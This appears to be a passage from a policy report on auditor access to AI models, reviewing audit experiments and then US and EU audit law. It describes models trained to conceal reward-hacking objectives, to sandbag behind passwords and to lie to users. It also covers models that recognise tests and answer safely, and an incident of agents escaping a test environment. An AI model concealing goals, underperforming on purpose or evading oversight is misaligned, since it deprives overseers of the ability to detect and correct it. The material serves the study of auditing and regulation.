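The first task is to estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups that a model approves:

Δ = |P(ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

Here ŷ is the model's decision, with 1 for yes, and A is the person's group. The CV-screening tool in the earlier example passed 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, so its gap is |0.27 − 0.30| = 0.03. An auditor who sends four CVs, two from each sex, can't measure this gap accurately, because each pass rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 50 CVs from each sex, the standard error is still about 0.09, three times the gap. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 4,100 CVs from each sex.

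A small gap in pass rates can coincide with a low adverse impact ratio. Pass rates of 6% and 3% differ by 0.03, but their ratio is 0.5, far below the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 invented cases with five inputs, one of which was the person's group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap in treatment between groups varied widely across classifiers. They used 1,155 of the classifiers to train the probes and 253 to test them. The probes received 4 to 100 queries and had 500 to 200,000 parameters.

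Deeper access reduced the error less than more queries or a larger probe did. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates, and access to hidden layers added little. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

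The result for computing power probably doesn't apply to real audits, because an auditor can calculate two pass rates in a spreadsheet, while the probes had to learn to do something similar from a long list of inputs and distances between data points. With 100 queries, some of the smaller probes had only one or two units in each layer.

### Manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The probe has to identify which responses are genuine. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task and allowed the probes up to 1,400 queries per classifier.

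The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only yes-or-no answers, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or how many queries they had. A "yes" doesn't show which input produced it, so a probe would have needed to learn the whole model to detect manipulation.

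On average across all query allowances and probe sizes, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the bare answer. Larger probes rarely helped.

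Data and computing power therefore couldn't replace access here. Even with the gains from access, detection averaged only about 0.69, which is far from reliable, though that average includes probes that saw a single query per model and did little better than guessing. The experiment also assumes that a cheating developer hands over real activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than one answer, but they didn't test a developer who tried to fake them. A tamper-evident record tying each answer to its input, like the one Ghanem and Al-Bander want, might expose a swapped input without revealing any hidden layers.

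### Lies told by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each conversation, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction, which the probe doesn't receive, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. There were about 450 statements and more than 5,000 conversations for each model.

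These are the average AUROC scores across the four models, using the largest probe:

| What the probe receives | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer provided almost all the benefit of seeing inside the model. Without any hidden layer, thirty times as many conversations didn't quite make up the difference. Extra computing power made little difference. With 3,000 conversations, a probe 25 times larger improved performance by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

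The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On Qwen, access to one hidden layer scored 0.98 with 100 conversations, while access to only text and probabilities scored 0.88 with 3,000. On Mistral the order was reversed, at 0.85 and 0.88, and on Gemma the two options tied at 0.93. Extra data therefore made up for the lack of hidden-layer access on Mistral and Gemma but not on Qwen, so a regulator who tested only one model could draw a conclusion that doesn't hold for others.

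Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie: a model denies knowing an answer when the user has announced a harmful purpose, picks a wrong multiple-choice option for such a user, or describes its own character falsely. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

More access didn't always help with the new lies. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's score fell from 0.57 with text and probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, no better than guessing, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. But on the denials of knowledge, full access raised Mistral's score from 0.41 with text alone to 0.68. Extra training data, which had helped with the original lies, slightly lowered the average score on new ones for every probe that used hidden layers.

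A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie. They never received the instruction, but Goyal and colleagues recorded the activations while the model was processing the whole conversation, including the instruction. Some of the large gain from the first hidden layer may therefore come from traces of the instruction, which wouldn't be there if a model lied without being told to.

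### Human teams looking for hidden objectives

Unlike a probe, which tests for one fixed thing, human auditors have to work out what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could do this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score in training even when that conflicts with what its developer wants. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

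Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This supports deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and the comparison doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the successful team had both. Training data can be decisive for some faults. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that query-only audits rarely exposed a loyalty planted in a model, even when the auditor knew whom it favoured, whereas a check of the training data flagged it.

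Deeper access helped much less in a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute with partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two that sandbagged in tests and three that were harmless. The team also gave some of the five odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

The auditing team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Examining activations worked better than querying and pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but the double negatives also caused false alarms. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to sixteen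 sample answers per test. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

The ability to train the models was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do. The training worked only with answers from the same kind of test, and not with tasks where the models weren't sandbagging, so an auditor has to know which ability to look for and have a correct example of it.

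### AI auditors and better tools

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when questioned. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and its set of tools varied between investigations. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour.

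With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI write many varied opening passages, which the model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations sometimes beat plain chat, but none did as well as the best query tools. One activation tool, which pushed the model's activations in the direction of honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

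The AI auditor also made poor use of good tools. When it had the plain-text tool but no second AI to write passages for it, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. In other runs, the internal evidence pointed clearly towards the hidden behaviour, but the auditor still asked the wrong questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what the tools offer and what the auditor does with them may narrow as AI auditors improve. Their results therefore show only what one fairly weak auditor could do with the tools of early 2026.

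The way the researchers hid the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training a test model to have a fault can damage it in other ways, and that the amount of damage is associated with how well some auditing tools appear to work. They planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models. All three of their white-box tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. A tool's success on a single set of test models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a commercial model.

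Query-only auditing did very well in two experiments on medical prediction models, which are much closer to the CV tool than to a frontier model. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths from a type of stroke and planted a false pattern in some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given a calculator that could run code, found the pattern in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on clean networks. It did equally well with the weights and with queries alone. Without the calculator, it could reliably read the weights of only the smallest networks, so its success depended on the ability to compute.

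In their second study, which used data from real stroke patients, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with 8 clean ones (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). Using only queries, the AI auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes. But it also reported hundreds of other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but tiny effects, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't found in the model. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, so a regulator would have learned very little from counting reported problems.

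The conditions favoured the auditor. Its instructions named the three types of flaw to look for, and the planted flaws were large. An ordinary program that Liu and Yang wrote to search for those types found all 24. The auditor also received the model's exact numerical score for every patient it invented, which Goyal and colleagues count as a step above receiving the prediction alone. A developer who offered "black-box access" as yes-or-no answers would be giving auditors less than this. Similarly, a public chat window may not allow the plain-text prompts that worked best for Sheshadri and colleagues.

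### Models that recognise tests

Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Even partial recognition can make an audit based on outputs much less likely to find a problem. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 real requests, but recognises 90% of an auditor's requests as tests and answers those safely. The auditor would then get harmful answers to only 1 in 10,000 requests on average. If the model recognised no tests, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 3,000 requests would be about 5%. With 90% recognition, it is about 74%. The auditor could compensate by sending ten times as many requests, but only if they knew the recognition rate. If the model recognises every test, no number of requests will reveal the problem.

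Here too, more data of the same kind can't replace a different kind of access. Records of real use would help, because they show what the model did when nobody was testing it, though the auditor would have to trust that they were complete. More realistic tests would also help, but to design them the auditor has to know what the model treats as a sign of a test. Fine-tuning can bring out some hidden abilities, as it did in the sandbagging game, but another team had trained the sandbagging models in that game to hide their abilities unless a password appeared. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to bring out the abilities of a model that decides for itself when to underperform.

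Access to internals gives auditors another source of evidence but does not guarantee success. An auditor might train a probe to detect signs that a model recognises a test. The probe could fail as the lie detectors did, by learning what recognition looks like in the researchers' examples and missing it in other situations.

### How far the results carry over

The small classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks each have fewer than 900 parameters and take five inputs, so a figure such as "100 queries are enough" is unlikely to hold for a language model that accepts any text. The reasons behind the results are more likely to carry over, because estimating an average will always take many outputs and a yes-or-no output will always reveal little about how it was produced. The same caution about figures applies to Liu and Yang's medical models, which have few enough inputs for an auditor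 to vary each one and map most of the model's behaviour, something an auditor can't do with a frontier model.

Researchers also know the right answers, which auditors usually don't. To train a lie detector, Goyal and colleagues needed up to 3,000 conversations already labelled as honest or dishonest. An auditor of the in-house frontier model would have no labelled examples of the lies that matter most. They would have to train the detector on lies produced for that purpose and hope that it worked on others, so 0.67 is a more realistic guide to its performance than 0.99. Goyal and colleagues' contour maps also show the best of 64 runs on the test examples for each combination, and an auditor without an answer key couldn't tell which run was best.

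Developers may cooperate less with auditors than the researchers did in these experiments. There, auditors received all the access the rules specified, and teams in the sandbagging game could prepare their methods before the timed period began. Goyal and colleagues contrast this with the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, so extra computing power wouldn't have made up for the limits on their access.

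More access can make an audit worse, because auditors have limited time and can mistake noise for evidence. In these experiments, extra access sometimes led an AI auditor to pursue false confessions or made a lie detector too specialised. Which kind of access helped also depended on the question. One hidden layer near the output was almost enough to detect a familiar type of lie, but the layer nearest the input still helped when the developer was swapping answers. A law that required the deepest access for every audit would make developers provide a lot that auditors couldn't use.

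The evidence that black-box access is enough comes mainly from audits of small models in which the auditors were told what type of flaw to look for, and from comparisons that used poor white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues' best query tool still failed in 42% of runs. Queries did worst when something had been deliberately hidden, as with the swapped answers, the sandbagging models and the concealed objective. Deliberate concealment is one of the main worries about frontier models. None of these experiments tested whether an auditor could do without internal documents, access logs or interviews.

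## Access rules in American frontier AI law

Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (H.R. 9925), both specify what a frontier developer's auditor may see. They share long passages word for word, but some of their differences determine whether an auditor can interview engineers or only read what the engineers wrote.

### Illinois and access to "materials"

SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit requirement applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each year, such a company must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with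 each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor has to check whether the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but not whether it reported them to the state.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of anything the company published under the Act. Materials are normally things an auditor can read or carry away, such as policies, test results, logs and emails. Model weights might also count, but interviews with engineers don't, and on a strict reading neither does querying the model. Yet the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has empowered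 the senior staff responsible for them, which is hard to judge from documents alone. The Act also requires work consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, so an auditor could refuse to sign the report without interviews, but the access clause wouldn't compel the company to grant them.

The words "reasonably necessary" tie access to the auditor's duties, which depend on what the company promises in its framework. If the company commits to run a named biology test before each release and hold back any model that scores above 60%, the auditor needs the test records and the release decisions. If the company commits only to "consider" biological risk, the minutes of one meeting may be enough. Because the company writes the framework, it partly decides how much the auditor can ask for. The Act does not specify who settles disputes over what is necessary or set a deadline for handing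 materials over.

The company may also impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act mentions on-site review, confidentiality terms, and restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, but the company may impose others. The Act doesn't require restrictions to be reasonable or proportionate.

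A ban on copying records can change what an audit finds, though on-site review alone may hinder the auditor little. Suppose the developer of the in-house frontier model has an access log with two million entries for the year, and 50 of them record someone giving the model a permission it should not have had. An auditor who can load the log into their own software can search for permission changes and should find all 50 quickly. An auditor who has to read randomly chosen entries on a screen, at 200 a day for 20 days, will read 4,000 and have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 50. The company could provide search tools on site, but the Act doesn't require it to.

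The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed, but it doesn't have to list what the company withheld. A careful reader might infer some scope limitations from what is missing, but most readers will get only a redacted copy, which makes this harder. According to Cooley's summary of the law, the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but the enacted text entitles them only to the redacted version, even on request. The company must keep an unredacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted report held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

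The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include failing to have the required audit but not refusing the auditor access. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the promised access does not meet the Act's requirement, but a court would have to accept that argument before a company paid a penalty for withholding a document.

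The access clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, 2026, matches the enacted clause word for word, including every restriction that companies may impose. The Senate adopted two later amendments on May 21, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but neither changed the clause.

The definition of a frontier developer changed between the May 19 text and the Act. Under the May 19 text, a company that trained a frontier model didn't count as the developer of a version that an unaffiliated company made from it, and the unaffiliated company could become a frontier developer itself. The Act contains neither rule, so companies that release their weights and companies that adapt those weights will have to work out from the general definition which of them must hire an auditor.

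### Personnel and systems in the federal audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte, has text dated July 22. If Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, a member would have to reintroduce it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a separate federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced.

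The FRONTIER Act would require an annual compliance audit of large frontier developers. These are companies that have crossed the same 10^26 threshold and that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would get timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the audit.

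The word "personnel" gives the auditor a basis for demanding interviews. If managers had overruled the safety team about the in-house frontier model without writing it down, an auditor in Illinois would have no right to the evidence, but a federal auditor could ask the people involved. The bill doesn't define "systems". If the word means the AI models, the auditor could query the model. If it means the company's other software, the auditor could check whether the model's monitoring software is switched on. Access to a system would include fine-tuning the model or reading its activations only if that were "reasonably necessary", which is hard to argue when the auditor just has to establish whether the company kept its promises.

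The federal text would give auditors better access than Illinois does, but less to check. The federal auditor would assess only whether the company complied with its own framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks the reports published with new models and the company's statements about risk. Both texts let the developer impose the same security protocols for the same purposes, and neither requires the protocols to be reasonable.

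Two provisions of the bill conflict over who would see the unredacted audit report. The audit clause gives a redacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme. A general rule on redactions requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. That rule appears to cover published audit reports, but a developer could cite the audit clause to argue that the Under Secretary is entitled only to the redacted copy.

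The bill is clearer and much tougher on penalties. Any violation of the section that contains the access clause could cost up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that blocked interviews for 30 days could face a penalty of up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' reports.

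### A licensed assessor for the largest developers

Very large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The assessment would cover both released models and those used only internally.

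This is an adequacy assessment, so the IVO needs a standard from outside the company's framework. The bill supplies one by defining risk mitigation as acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, although many people would find a 1% annual chance of such a disaster unacceptable. Nobody knows how to measure that probability well, and an IVO could reach almost any conclusion by changing it. At 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion a year and the model fails.

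Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. This could settle some arguments about access in advance. If an approved plan included fine-tuning a model to find out what a thief could do with it, the developer would struggle to claim that fine-tuning wasn't reasonably necessary for the assessment.

The IVO would get access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems on request. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as access to "unredacted materials, records, and assessments", which leaves out the interviews and system access that distinguish the clause from the Illinois one, but a court would go by the bill's text.

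The developer could still impose security protocols, but they would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, meaning no more restrictive than that purpose requires. A ban on copying source code might qualify, but a ban on all notes would be hard to defend. The developer might be able to keep the access log on its premises, but would have trouble justifying a refusal to let the IVO search it there with software. Unlike the annual audit clause, this clause doesn't list cybersecurity or national security among the permitted purposes. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a company can call its model weights a trade secret.

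An IVO must also describe in its report any material limitation on scope, access or information. The Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time as the developer, before the developer could redact anything. The US attorney general could get the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. Officials who thought the public version hid too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

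The IVO has its own reason to record refusals. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and could show that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

The reports would come at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report this. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

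A developer would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on the work, or 90 days after the developer qualified as very large, whichever was later. Since the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers could go about 18 months after enactment without an IVO, or longer if few auditors applied. If no organisation ever qualified, the duty would never start, leaving only the annual compliance audit.

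The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Developers (all above 10^26 operations) | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
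| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the Act's framework and transparency section | Compliance with the developer's framework | Adequacy of framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, personnel, systems, other information | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Limits on security protocols | Must serve a listed purpose | Must serve a listed purpose | Reasonable and narrowly tailored |
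| Duty to report limits on access | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Continuous, with reports at least every six months |
| Start | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after qualifying, if later | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying, if later | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence, or 90 days after qualifying, if later |
| Officials entitled to the unredacted report | None | Apparently the Under Secretary | Under Secretary; US attorney general on request |
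| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Does refusing access count as a violation? | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The IVO clause is clearly the strongest, though more because of its rules about access than the access itself, which is nearly the same as in the federal annual audit. The IVO can challenge an excessive restriction, must disclose the restrictions that remain, and sends the result directly to a regulator. Illinois could adopt the last two rules without giving auditors access to any more documents.

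### California's auditor laws and the ASSURE Act

California's AI audit legislation has so far dealt more with auditors than with audits. SB 813 creates the framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates the state registry of auditors. The governor's office describes the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

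According to a California Senate committee's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, from January 1, 2027, an auditor would have to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before doing any "covered audit", pay a fee, and provide details of its protocols. A covered audit was one that a state statute required an independent third party to carry out. The agency would keep reports made through an official channel for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled and for ten more years, and could share them with other agencies for enforcement.

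If the enacted law keeps that definition, the registry will at first have little effect on frontier developers, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A developer that voluntarily hires an auditor could choose an unregistered one, and what the auditor sees would depend on the contract between them. The registry would become important if California required audits, because the state would already have a list of auditors and some information about how they work.

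Other states are at earlier stages. New York has two pending bills on AI verifiers, S10373 and A11636, and Virginia has chosen to conduct a study.

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. The state would assign these evaluators, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, developers choose their own auditors. AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

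Bauer-Kahan's office bases its case on recent incidents. It argues that it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government, and that much of what the public knows about such events therefore comes from voluntary reports. Illinois's wording would raise the same problem, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident there only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the incidents of summer 2026 and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

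An embedded evaluator could avoid several problems with the Illinois clause. Someone who works alongside the safety team may hear about an overruled objection even without knowing that there was a document to request. But being embedded doesn't by itself give an evaluator access to files. The arrangement's value will depend on what the final bill lets evaluators read, whom it lets them question, and whether it limits security protocols as the FRONTIER Act does for IVOs. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 but expects legislators to fix its technical problems first.

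### Who a 10^26 threshold leaves out

The Illinois law and both federal checks apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, this threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and SB 1047 used it before SB 53 did. While SB 53 awaited the governor's decision in 2025, very few models exceeded the threshold, but MultiState expected more to do so soon. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

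Anthropic has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" in the legal sense.

This doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic from audits. The duty falls on companies, and a single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the model. The Illinois General Assembly, however, only required companies' frameworks to cover their frontier models, and the reports published with new models have the same limit. If a developer has one model above the threshold and five below it, the auditor may have no legal reason to examine how the company tested those five. The company could voluntarily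 include them in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check whether it kept its promises about them.

Whether a model exceeds the threshold also depends on how the company counts operations. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act add the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train would exceed the threshold after two upgrades of 2 × 10^25 each. Neither mentions the computing that a large model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, so a small model that gets much of its ability from a large one can stay below the threshold. Unless Anthropic counted operations in the same way as the laws, its figures don't show how many of its models the laws miss.

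Four imaginary companies show how the threshold interacts with the revenue and spending tests. The established leader has $20 billion in annual revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI, and has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The efficient rival has $10 billion in annual revenue, spends $5 billion a year on AI, and has trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations. The lab without sales has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI, and has used 2 × 10^26 operations. The smaller developer has $600 million in annual revenue, spends $200 million a year on AI, and has an older, weaker model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

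| Company | Illinois audit | Federal annual audit | Federal IVO | ASSURE Act evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient rival | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lab without sales | No | No | No | Yes |
| Smaller developer | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The efficient rival is the most worrying case. Its model is as capable as the leader's and it meets every financial test in the FRONTIER Act, including those for the largest developers, but it needs no auditor. Illinois would instead require an audit of the smaller developer, whose model is probably the least dangerous of the four. The lab without sales is exempt because the Illinois and federal rules both apply only to developers with revenue.

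The ASSURE Act would include all four because it changes both tests. According to Mowshowitz, its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, and a developer counts as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The lower compute threshold would cover some models that pose little danger, but the spending test would spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. Those companies would still have to report incidents and assess their models for catastrophic risk.

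Even the lower threshold may have to fall over time to keep covering models of the same capability. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027, well below the ASSURE Act's threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But it would authorise the Under Secretary only to "increase" the threshold, and the review every two years would consider only whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary therefore could not lower the threshold if dangerous models were falling below it. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would solve this, although developers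 would then be less certain about their future obligations.

Illinois or Congress could keep a compute threshold, which lets companies calculate in advance whether they will cross it, but require any company that crosses it once to include all its advanced models in the framework and the audit. This would cover an established leader's smaller models, but not the models of an efficient rival that never crosses the threshold. Covering the rival would require a lower threshold or an alternative test based on spending or performance.

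Outsiders would also have trouble checking which companies are above the line. Anthropic reports that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. In Illinois, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that do. A company that believes all its models fall below 10^26 operations files nothing and hires no auditor. The training records that could prove it wrong stay inside the company unless the attorney general investigates, because the Act gives access only to an auditor the company has already hired.

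## Access rules in the EU and for hiring tools

An auditor in Illinois can ask for any "reasonably necessary" materials in any order. Under the EU AI Act, outside examiners start with documents and data, and can get access to the model or its source code only when those prove insufficient. But most systems classed as high-risk because of their use can go on sale without outside examination.

### Providers that assess themselves

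The Act classes a system as high-risk for one of two reasons. It may serve a purpose in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit, education and policing. Or it may be a product that already needs outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. In both cases the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements.

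For seven of the eight areas, including hiring, the provider does this alone, so the vendor of the CV-screening tool would assess its own product. Under Article 43, as reproduced in Springlex, an online edition of the Act, these providers follow the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. The provider confirms that it has a proper quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it designed the system as the documentation describes.

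The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote facial recognition. A provider may also assess itself in this area, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Otherwise it normally has to hire a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. New standards will therefore tend to reduce the number of outside assessments in this area.

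AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own safety law. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to give notified bodies for these products more access. Its recitals call this a "technical correction". These bodies already had the Act's rights to data, tests and models. They now also check the quality management system and may enter the premises where the company designs and tests the AI. But the regulation also moved machinery out of this scheme and confirmed that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

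### Lighter means first

*Annex VII*, on the European Commission's website, sets out the procedure for notified bodies, including what they may see. A notified body starts with the technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the provider's training, validation and test data, limited to what its task requires. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

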